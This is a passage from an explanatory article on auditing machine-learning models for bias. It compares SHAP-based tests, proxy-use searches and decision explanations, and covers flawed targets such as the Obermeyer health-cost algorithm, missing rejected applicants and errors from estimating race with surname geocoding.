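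A model can satisfy demographic parity without equal treatment, because two effects can cancel. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, the model adds two features together. In one group, the first feature is usually around 2 and the second around −2. In the other group, these values are reversed. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Mougan and colleagues calculate the SHAP values by subtracting each group's own average, which leaves only a difference in the shape of the distributions. SHAP would normally subtract the average over everyone, which is 0 here. The first feature's SHAP values would then average +2 in one group and −2 in the other, so the inspector could separate the groups almost perfectly. Lundberg's method would also detect this case, because each feature would show a 4-point difference between the groups, with opposite signs.

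The researchers compared the inspector with simpler classifiers on simulated data. One classifier predicted the group from the model's inputs, and another predicted it from the model's predictions. In each simulation, two features were unrelated to the group and a third was a proxy whose strength the researchers varied.

In the "indirect" simulation, the outcome depended on all three features. The inspector's AUC rose steadily with the strength of the proxy, while the AUC of the classifier given only the predictions rose less. The smaller rise is expected because the unrelated features add noise to the prediction. Even if the third feature revealed the group perfectly, a classifier given only the sum of three equally important features could reach an AUC of only about 0.77.

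In the "uninformative" simulation, the outcome depended only on the two unrelated features, so the proxy did not help the model predict it. The inspector's score correctly stayed near 0.5, but the classifier that used the inputs still gave a false alarm. The inspector's main advantage over a test of the data alone is that it is largely unaffected by proxies that the model does not use.

They also applied the inspector to US census data, comparing pairs of racial groups on four prediction tasks. When they assigned people to groups at random, the AUC was 0.501. The table gives some of the results for the real groups.

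| Prediction | Groups | AUC from SHAP values | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Asian and Other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| High income | White and Black | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| High income | Black and Mixed | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Employment | Black and Other | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian and Mixed | 0.75 | 0.51 |

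The last two rows show the difference between the standards most clearly. For commuting, the predicted probabilities for Asian and Black people differed by only about 1 percentage point on average, yet the SHAP values distinguished the groups fairly well. For income, education was a major source of the differences, according to an analysis of the inspector.

### Should a test flag a model with equal outputs?

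The inspector can flag a model whose outputs are the same for both groups. Mougan and colleagues regard this as an advantage rather than a flaw. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, which includes the same work, argues that a model may favour a group through one feature and disadvantage it through another, so individuals still face "distinct, biased decision logic" based on their group.

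That description does not fit the example with two cancelling effects, in which the model applies the same formula to everyone and only people's features differ. Mougan and colleagues illustrate equal treatment with blind peer review, where reviewers judge papers without knowing the authors' country. But if papers from one country were better on average, reviewers who judged only quality would fail the test, because the contribution of quality would differ between the countries.

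It is still worth checking how a model produces equal outputs. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues found that neural networks often achieve demographic parity by using information about people's race or gender. The more strongly the researchers enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from the network's internal state. An outcome gap of zero would not reveal this. The inspector might detect it if it affected the SHAP values, but Lohaus and colleagues examined the networks' internal states, not SHAP values.

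The inspector's AUC is also a poor measure of harm. A high AUC shows that the features the model uses encode the group, but the AUC doesn't depend on how much those features change the score. In the neighbourhood example, the best possible inspector has an AUC of 0.80. If the lender reduced the effect of neighbourhood from 0.4 to 0.004, the outcome gap would shrink from 0.24 to 0.0024, but the AUC would stay at 0.80 because neighbourhood's SHAP values would still reveal the group just as well.

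### Scoring features by their effect on the gap

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, apply the Shapley formula to the gap instead of the prediction. They give each person's prediction a positive sign in group 0 and a negative sign in group 1, and divide it by the group's share of the population:

$$g_a(x)=f(x)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{P(a)}$$

Here *a* is the person's group, 0 or 1. The population average of this quantity is the outcome gap. The researchers use the quantity in the value function, calculate each person's Shapley values as usual, and average them across people, so the averages add up to the gap.

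This is the same calculation as Lundberg's in a different order. The sign and the group's share are fixed for each person, so they multiply that person's ordinary SHAP values. Averaging the results gives the mean SHAP value in group 0 minus the mean in group 1. With the same value function, the two methods therefore give identical numbers for every feature. Begley and colleagues also show how to adapt the calculation to other definitions of fairness, including equalised odds, which compares people with the same true outcome.

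Their experiment on the Adult data directly tests the audit inference. Dimanov and others had shown that a developer can retrain a model so that a protected attribute appears unimportant, with little change to the predictions. When Begley and colleagues did this for sex, the retrained model no longer used the sex column, but it gave the same prediction as before for more than 98% of the test records, and the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The fairness score for sex fell to zero, while the scores for marital status and relationship rose.

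Because the total must equal the gap, the researchers conclude that a developer cannot hide unfairness by manipulating these explanations. That holds only for the total, since a developer can still move shares from one feature to another, as this experiment did. An auditor who looked only at the score for sex would make the same mistake as with an ordinary SHAP ranking.

They also compared each feature's contribution to the gap with its contribution to accuracy. Marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature and was also a major source of the gap. After they adjusted the model to nearly close the gap, the effects of marital status and other features remained, but sex and relationship almost exactly offset them. The decomposition shows this offset, which matters if the law restricts using sex to achieve parity.

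*Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, from February, uses retraining instead. To calculate the occlusion score, the researchers remove a feature, train a new model and subtract the original gap from the new one. A negative score means the gap was smaller without the feature. They calculate the permutation score the same way, but shuffle the feature's values among the records instead of removing the feature. In Papanikou and colleagues' experiment on Adult, sex had an occlusion score of −0.013.

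The researchers first simulated 1,000 records with ten features. Five affected the outcome, and two of those had higher averages in the protected group. Both methods correctly gave these two strongly negative scores. On the Adult data, being listed as a husband had the most negative occlusion score. Working hours contributed to both the gap and accuracy, so removing them would trade accuracy for a smaller gap. In German Credit, loan size and duration were useful for prediction without adding to the gap, though the unreliable sex column makes that result hard to interpret.

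Retraining the model without a feature can miss bias when there are several proxies. If a dataset records neighbourhood twice, removing either column changes nothing, because the new model uses the other. Both columns get an occlusion score of zero even though the gap is 0.24. The paper acknowledges that permutation has this problem too, and suggests shuffling related features together when the relationships are known.

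For the real datasets, the researchers used a faster method that also reduces this problem. They trained 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the records and a random fifth of the columns, and compared the average gap of the models that lacked a feature with the average gap of all the models. Suppose any model with at least one neighbourhood column has a gap of 0.24 and any other model has no gap. A single neighbourhood column would score about −0.048, and each of two identical columns about −0.038. The duplicate doesn't hide the effect here, because most of the models that lack one copy also lack the other. But these scores describe the small models, not the one the lender uses, and an auditor can't calculate them without the training data.

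### Changing the data and keeping the model

Adler and colleagues' indirect-influence audit removes the information about an attribute from all the columns and reruns the same model. To test it, they created one column with row numbers, another with twice the row number and a third with the negative of the row number. They trained a decision tree that used only the first column, so scrambling either of the other two had no effect on its predictions. When the audit removed the information in any one of the three from all the columns, the tree did little better than guessing.

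The audit can measure either lost accuracy or changed decisions. Measuring changed decisions is better for finding bias, since accuracy alone can miss a proxy. The table shows the share of decisions that stayed the same for a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset. The scrambling results come from an earlier method by Henelius and others.

| Feature | Unchanged after scrambling the column | Unchanged after removing its information from all columns |
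|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 94% | 56% |
| Education | 98% | 65% |
| Census weight | 99% | 83% |
| Relationship | 99% | 84% |
| Sex | 100% | 87% |
| Race | 100% | 92% |

Scrambling only the sex column changed almost no decisions, but removing information about sex from every column changed 13% of decisions, an influence that an ordinary test misses. Yet when the features were ranked by indirect influence, sex still came 13th of 14 and race last, so an auditor who looked only at the ranking would again find both at the bottom.

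Even the 13% is hard to interpret. Removing the information in the census weight changed 17% of decisions, although the other columns predicted this weight poorly. Some of the changes may therefore come from the alterations themselves rather than the tree's use of proxies. The audit also doesn't show which group the changed decisions had favoured.

Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023) change the data more selectively in *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*. They swap a feature's values and measure how far the distribution of predictions moves. To include indirect effects, they also swap the values of features that come later in a causal order, as a person's occupation comes after their sex. In the neighbourhood example, swapping group alone would not change the scores, but swapping group and neighbourhood together would. The method can examine any feature,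 even one nobody has identified as sensitive, but a large change shows only that the feature influences the predictions. An expert must decide whether that influence is a bias. The analyst also needs to know which features affect which others.

### Finding proxy use inside a model

A model can use a proxy without leaving a trace in its outputs. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that wants to lend to White people without showing a racial gap in its offers. The bank infers race from ZIP codes and also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline.

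In a simplified version, the bank makes offers to interested applicants from White areas and uninterested applicants from Black areas:

| Area | Interested in a loan | Offer | SHAP value, area | SHAP value, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Yes | Yes | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| White | No | No | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Black | Yes | No | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Black | No | Yes | +0.25 | +0.25 |

If half of each group is interested, both groups receive offers at the same rate, so the outcome gap is zero. The SHAP values also have the same distribution in both groups, so Lundberg's differences are zero and no inspector can do better than chance. But the rule depends on race and refuses every Black applicant who wants a loan.

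Datta and colleagues look for such rules by breaking the model's program into parts. Their algorithm checks every part for two properties: its result must be closely associated with the protected attribute, and it must influence the final decision. They measure the association between a part's result *X* and the group *Z* as

$$1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 1 if each reveals the other completely and 0 if they are independent. To measure influence, they replace the part's result for one person with the result for another, randomly chosen person, and calculate how often the decision changes. In the simplified example, the check for a Black area has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5 if the two groups are the same size and each area contains only one group.

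The measure works in both directions so that it doesn't flag every use of a column that reveals group membership. Suppose a bank lends in one White ZIP code and one Black ZIP code of equal size, and refuses everyone from two others. An applicant's ZIP code reveals race, but whether the bank lends there does not, so the algorithm finds no proxy use.

The algorithm requires access to the model's code, a dataset with group labels, and a developer who does not try to evade it. It can miss many weak proxies that are influential only together. Its verdict also depends on how the program is written, so two programs that always make the same decisions can get different verdicts. Datta and colleagues based their definition on the code because, as they prove, no definition based only on a model's behaviour can meet four conditions they consider natural. A person must still judge whether each proxy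 use is acceptable, for example as a business necessity.

For linear regression, Yeom and colleagues solve part of the problem of weak proxies. Instead of checking one column at a time, they search for any combination

$$P=\alpha_1\beta_1X_1+\dots+\alpha_n\beta_nX_n,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le1$$

where the β's are the model's coefficients. Each α sets how much of a column's effect to include. The association is the squared correlation between *P* and the group, and the influence is the variance of *P* divided by the variance of the model's output. A combination counts as a proxy if both exceed chosen thresholds.

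Testing columns in combination reverses the splitting of credit among similar columns. In the earlier example with four near-copies of neighbourhood and a savings account, each location column has an influence of only about 0.05. If savings are unrelated to location, the four columns' combined influence is about 0.86, with the same squared correlation of 0.36 with the group. A search for combinations would find them even though each ranks below the savings account.

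The exact search can be too hard to compute, so Yeom and colleagues also use a faster approximation. It can reliably show that a model has no proxy above the thresholds, but it may report proxies that do not exist.

The method can also find proxies in a model whose average outcomes are equal across groups. Yeom and colleagues imagine a policing model that gives members of one race higher risk scores. Someone tries to repair it by lowering the scores of a few members of that race until the racial averages match. The other members still have unfairly high scores, and the new model still contains the original biased one as a component.

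### Explaining one decision

An applicant may want to know whether a particular decision depended on a proxy. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, look for minimal explanations, which are sets of facts that guarantee the decision but would no longer do so if any fact were removed. Their algorithm starts with all of the applicant's features, removes them one at a time, and puts a feature back if the decision could change without it. A decision can have several minimal explanations, and the order of removal determines which one the algorithm finds.

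They then add rules about which combinations of features occur among real people. If everyone who could match an explanation belongs to the same protected group, the explanation is a proxy for that group, even if it doesn't include the protected attribute. They count a model as biased if, for at least one person, every explanation either includes the protected attribute or is a proxy for it.

In one example from the German Credit data, a model classifies a man as a good risk. The explanation for this classification includes his being single and borrowing to buy a car. The researchers found no single woman in the dataset who was borrowing for a car, so the explanation applies only to men. But this pattern is probably an artefact of the dataset's faulty codes for sex and marital status. If single women do borrow to buy cars, the explanation no longer identifies the applicant as a man, and the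 evidence of proxy discrimination disappears.

The method also needs rules without exceptions, so an explanation would not count as a proxy if 99% of the people who matched it were men. A test that uses proportions, such as the distributional proxy test, is more suitable for such cases.

### Choosing a test

The three audit questions are whether the model uses the protected column, whether its outputs differ between groups, and whether the data encode the group. The tests address different parts of these questions.

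| Test | What it answers | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP value of the protected column | Whether the model uses the column | Inputs and access to the model | Effects of other columns |
| Outcome gap | Whether outputs differ | Outputs and group labels | The source of the gap |
| Lundberg's differences, or Begley and colleagues' scores | Which features account for a difference in outputs | SHAP values and group labels | Differences in spread |
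| Occlusion and permutation scores | Whether outputs would differ less without a feature | Training data, group labels and retraining | Proxies with close substitutes |
| Equal treatment inspector | Whether the features the model uses encode the group | SHAP values and group labels | The size of the effect on scores |
| Indirect-influence audit | Whether removing group information changes the outputs | Inputs, group labels and the ability to run the model | Information that only a combination of columns reveals |
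| Search for proxy use | Whether the model uses the protected column or a stand-in for it | The model's code or coefficients, inputs and group labels | Proxies below the thresholds |
| Explanation of one decision | Whether a decision depends on the protected attribute or a stand-in | The model's logic and exact rules about real people | Proxies with exceptions |
| Classifier trained on the inputs | Whether the data encode the group | Inputs and group labels | Whether the model uses the information |

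An outside auditor who has only a lender's decisions and the applicants' groups can calculate the outcome gap but none of the other measures. An auditor who also has the inputs and can run the model can use Lundberg's differences to see which features account for the gap. Searching inside the model is most useful when the gap is zero but the auditor has reason to suspect that the developer achieved this by offsetting one use of a proxy with another.

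## Bias that remains invisible when the inputs are fully explained

An auditor who has found every proxy feature and measured its effect on the predictions can still miss bias that lies outside the inputs. The outcome the model learned to predict may be a poor measure for one group, or some people may be missing from the data. The auditor also often does not know who belongs to which group.

### When the target is wrong

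*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as support from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the next year, and health systems treated this as a measure of how much care the patient would need.

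The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 per Black patient and $34,059 per White patient.

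Both findings can be true because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. They cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

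An auditor checking demographic parity would have missed the bias against Black patients. The study's figures imply that about 4.5% of Black patients qualified automatically in a given year, compared with 2.8% of White patients. That gap favoured Black patients, but it was too small to match the difference in illness.

SHAP misses this bias because it explains the prediction of the recorded target. Let *y*\* be the value of the care a patient needs, *y* the value of the care the patient receives, *f* the prediction of *y*, and $\bar f$ the average prediction. Then

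$$y^*-\bar f=(f-\bar f)+(y-f)+(y^*-y)$$

The SHAP values add up to $f-\bar f$, the prediction minus the average prediction, and accuracy checks measure $y-f$, the care received minus the prediction. Neither includes $y^*-y$, the care the patient needed but did not get. For example, a patient needs $10,000 of care but receives $8,000. The model correctly predicts $8,000, and its average prediction is $5,000. The SHAP values add up to $3,000 and the prediction error is zero, so neither number includes the $2,000 of care the patient did not get.

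Error rates have the same blind spot if the auditor calculates them from the same target. In this invented example, a model predicts who will have high costs and is always right:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Need extra care | 20 | 40 |
| Have high costs | 20 | 20 |
| Selected by the model | 20 | 20 |
| High-cost people the model missed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| People in need the model missed | 0 of 20 | 20 of 40 |

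The model misses nobody in either group when measured against cost, but it misses half of those in need in group B. It selects 20% of each group, so there is no outcome gap either. If it relies only on past costs, and these are high for the same people, the SHAP values also have the same distribution in both groups, so tests for group differences in SHAP values would find none.

### Choosing a better target

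To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, none of which used race as an input. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
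| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a combination of health and cost, without removing any proxies, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It argued that cost was only one of several factors and that doctors' expertise mattered most. The study gives this defence little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant.

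New York regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, FOX 5 New York reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. A 2024 federal rule prohibits healthcare providers from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. A court has since struck down some of the rule's provisions, but Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026) describes the other requirements as intact.

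Later research has also used the case to develop ways of choosing targets and inputs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for comparing candidate targets and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the less biased ones. An auditor can use such a method only if the data contain a better target.

A replacement target can have a similar flaw. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of diabetes. A model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed someone may underestimate the risk in groups that see doctors less often. Using blood tests of everyone in the sample avoids this. The same concern applies to counts of chronic conditions, but Obermeyer and colleagues also found worse blood pressure and blood sugar results among Black patients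 at the same score.

A faulty target can make a harmful feature look useful. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider models that predict arrest as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there make more arrests for the same behaviour. This assumes that the area has little effect on offending. But the person is more likely to be arrested again, so adding the area to the model improves predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse. SHAP would correctly show that the area raises the predicted risk of arrest, but it would not show that this adjustment goes in the wrong direction for crime.

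Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic version of the health data that Obermeyer's team released. They trained one model on 150 features and another on the 128 that remained after removing demographic information and past costs. Both predicted future costs, but the smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases, and more of the patients it selected were Black.

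*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative ones in the training data increased unfairness considerably more than underrepresenting the group did. This suggests that faulty labels deserve at least as much attention as small samples.

### People missing from the data

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that there can be a gap among all applicants even when there is none among accepted applicants.

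In the neighbourhood example, people in *N* = 1 score 0.70 and everyone else scores 0.30. Suppose the lender approves scores above 0.5, so it accepts everyone in *N* = 1 and refuses everyone in *N* = 0. Suppose also that 75% of people would repay, whatever their group or neighbourhood. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the results are:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 200 |
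| Approved and repay | 600 | 150 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 150 | 600 |
| Approval rate among all who would repay | 80% | 20% |
| Approval rate among those known to have repaid | 100% | 100% |

If the auditor has only the funded loans, every borrower in the data lives in *N* = 1. The interventional SHAP value of neighbourhood is then 0.4 × (1 − 1) = 0 for all of them. Neighbourhood determined the outcome of every application, but it appears to have no importance because the rejected applicants are not in the data.

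Repayment records do not help the auditor detect the bias. Borrowers in both groups have the same score and repay at the same rate. The auditor also cannot use these records to test for equal opportunity, a standard that compares approval rates among people who repay. Everyone in the records received a loan, so the approval rate is always 100%, as Valdrighi and colleagues point out.

If the auditor had the refused applications, they could at least see that the lender approved 80% of one group and 20% of the other. But if people in *N* = 0 learn that they have no chance and stop applying, the lender will approve every applicant from both groups, and the gap will disappear from the application records too.

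Auditors can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but prediction errors can create a false difference between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated repayment rate equals its refusal rate times the average prediction error for its refused applicants. Suppose 75% of refused applicants in two equally creditworthy groups would have repaid, but a model predicts only 45%. If 20% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 were refused, this 30-point error lowers their estimated repayment rates from 75% to 69% and 51%, a false gap of 18 points.

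One remedy is to accept some applicants whom the lender would otherwise refuse, and see whether they repay. Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm encourages this. In simulations based partly on real data, it was about as fair as a version with access to everyone's true outcome. The cost to a real lender is that some of these extra loans will go unpaid.

Selection into the training data can also affect what a model learns about a group. Coots and colleagues describe a US score that predicts whether heart failure patients will die in hospital. Black patients in its training data died less often than others, possibly because those with better access to care were more likely to be included. The score might therefore underestimate Black patients' risk in hospitals that serve people with poor access to care.

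An audit of funded loans can still reveal errors that SHAP would miss. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues examined 79,251 loans from a US online platform whose pricing model excluded race and gender. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on its inputs. That model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk, which suggests the platform charged women relatively too much and Black borrowers relatively too little.

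SHAP could explain each of those risk estimates, but it could not show that they were too high for one group and too low for another. Comparing the estimates with actual repayments showed this. The comparison covered only people who had received loans, so it could not establish whether the platform had wrongly refused others. It also relied on estimates of borrowers' race and gender.

### When the auditor has to guess the group

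Except for mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race. A widely used way to estimate it from surnames and addresses is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG):

$$P(r\mid s,g)\propto P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)$$

Here *r* is race, *s* is surname and *g* is the area where the applicant lives. Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and that 3 in 10,000 Black people live in the applicant's area, compared with 1 in 10,000 White people. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%.

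In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (March 2026), Xin, Hooker and Huang tested a version of this method that also uses first names. They took 1.85 million licensed drivers from North Carolina's voter register, which records self-reported race, and assigned each driver the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender. The premiums were for a standard car and a driver with good credit and a clean record, so racial differences in premiums could come only from ZIP code, age and gender.

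The method identified race correctly for 81% of the drivers, but it labelled 32% of Black drivers as White, and 22% of the people it labelled Black were White. Such errors tend to make the groups' averages more alike. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced each premium with the average for the driver's reported race, then compared the estimated groups. People labelled Black averaged $2.08 a month above the average for White drivers, and people labelled White averaged $0.37 above it. The measured gap was $1.71 instead of the true $2.66.

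With the original premiums, however, the estimated gap was larger than the true one:

| Monthly premium compared with White drivers | Reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Using estimated race still overstated the gap for Black drivers after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment. The gap was $2.27 with estimated race and $1.74 with reported race.

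In the neighbourhood example, labels with the same accuracy can make the measured gap too small or too large. The true gap in average scores is 0.24. If an auditor mislabels a random 20% of each group, the measured gap shrinks to 0.144. If the auditor instead assigns everyone in *N* = 1 to group 0 and everyone in *N* = 0 to group 1, the labels are again 80% correct, but the measured gap grows to 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 because the auditor is now comparing neighbourhoods rather than groups.

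In the North Carolina data, the more a ZIP code's Black population exceeded the statewide share, the more the method also tended to overcount Black residents. The remaining errors were related to premiums even after the researchers accounted for local racial composition and economic conditions.

These figures may not carry over to lending. Premiums in the study depended heavily on ZIP code, which the method also used to estimate race, whereas a loan model may rely more on an applicant's own finances. But earlier mortgage studies that Xin and colleagues review also found errors in both directions, so an auditor cannot assume that results based on estimated race are a lower limit.

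A draft Colorado rule from 2023 would have required life insurers to test for gaps using estimated race, and to look for the inputs causing a gap only if it was statistically significant and large enough. If the test understated a gap, the audit could end before anyone examined a proxy. The CFPB also used estimated race in several car-loan cases between 2013 and 2016, before it abandoned disparate impact.

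Correcting a model using estimated groups is also unreliable. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can satisfy demographic parity for the estimated groups but not for the real ones. Xin and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could hold people's reported race and run the tests without giving that data to insurers.

If group labels are missing for only some people, the auditor still has to separate the effect of the missing labels from ordinary variation between runs. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) does this by also comparing repeated runs with complete labels.

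As the experiments described earlier showed, people can also make SHAP reports misleading on purpose.
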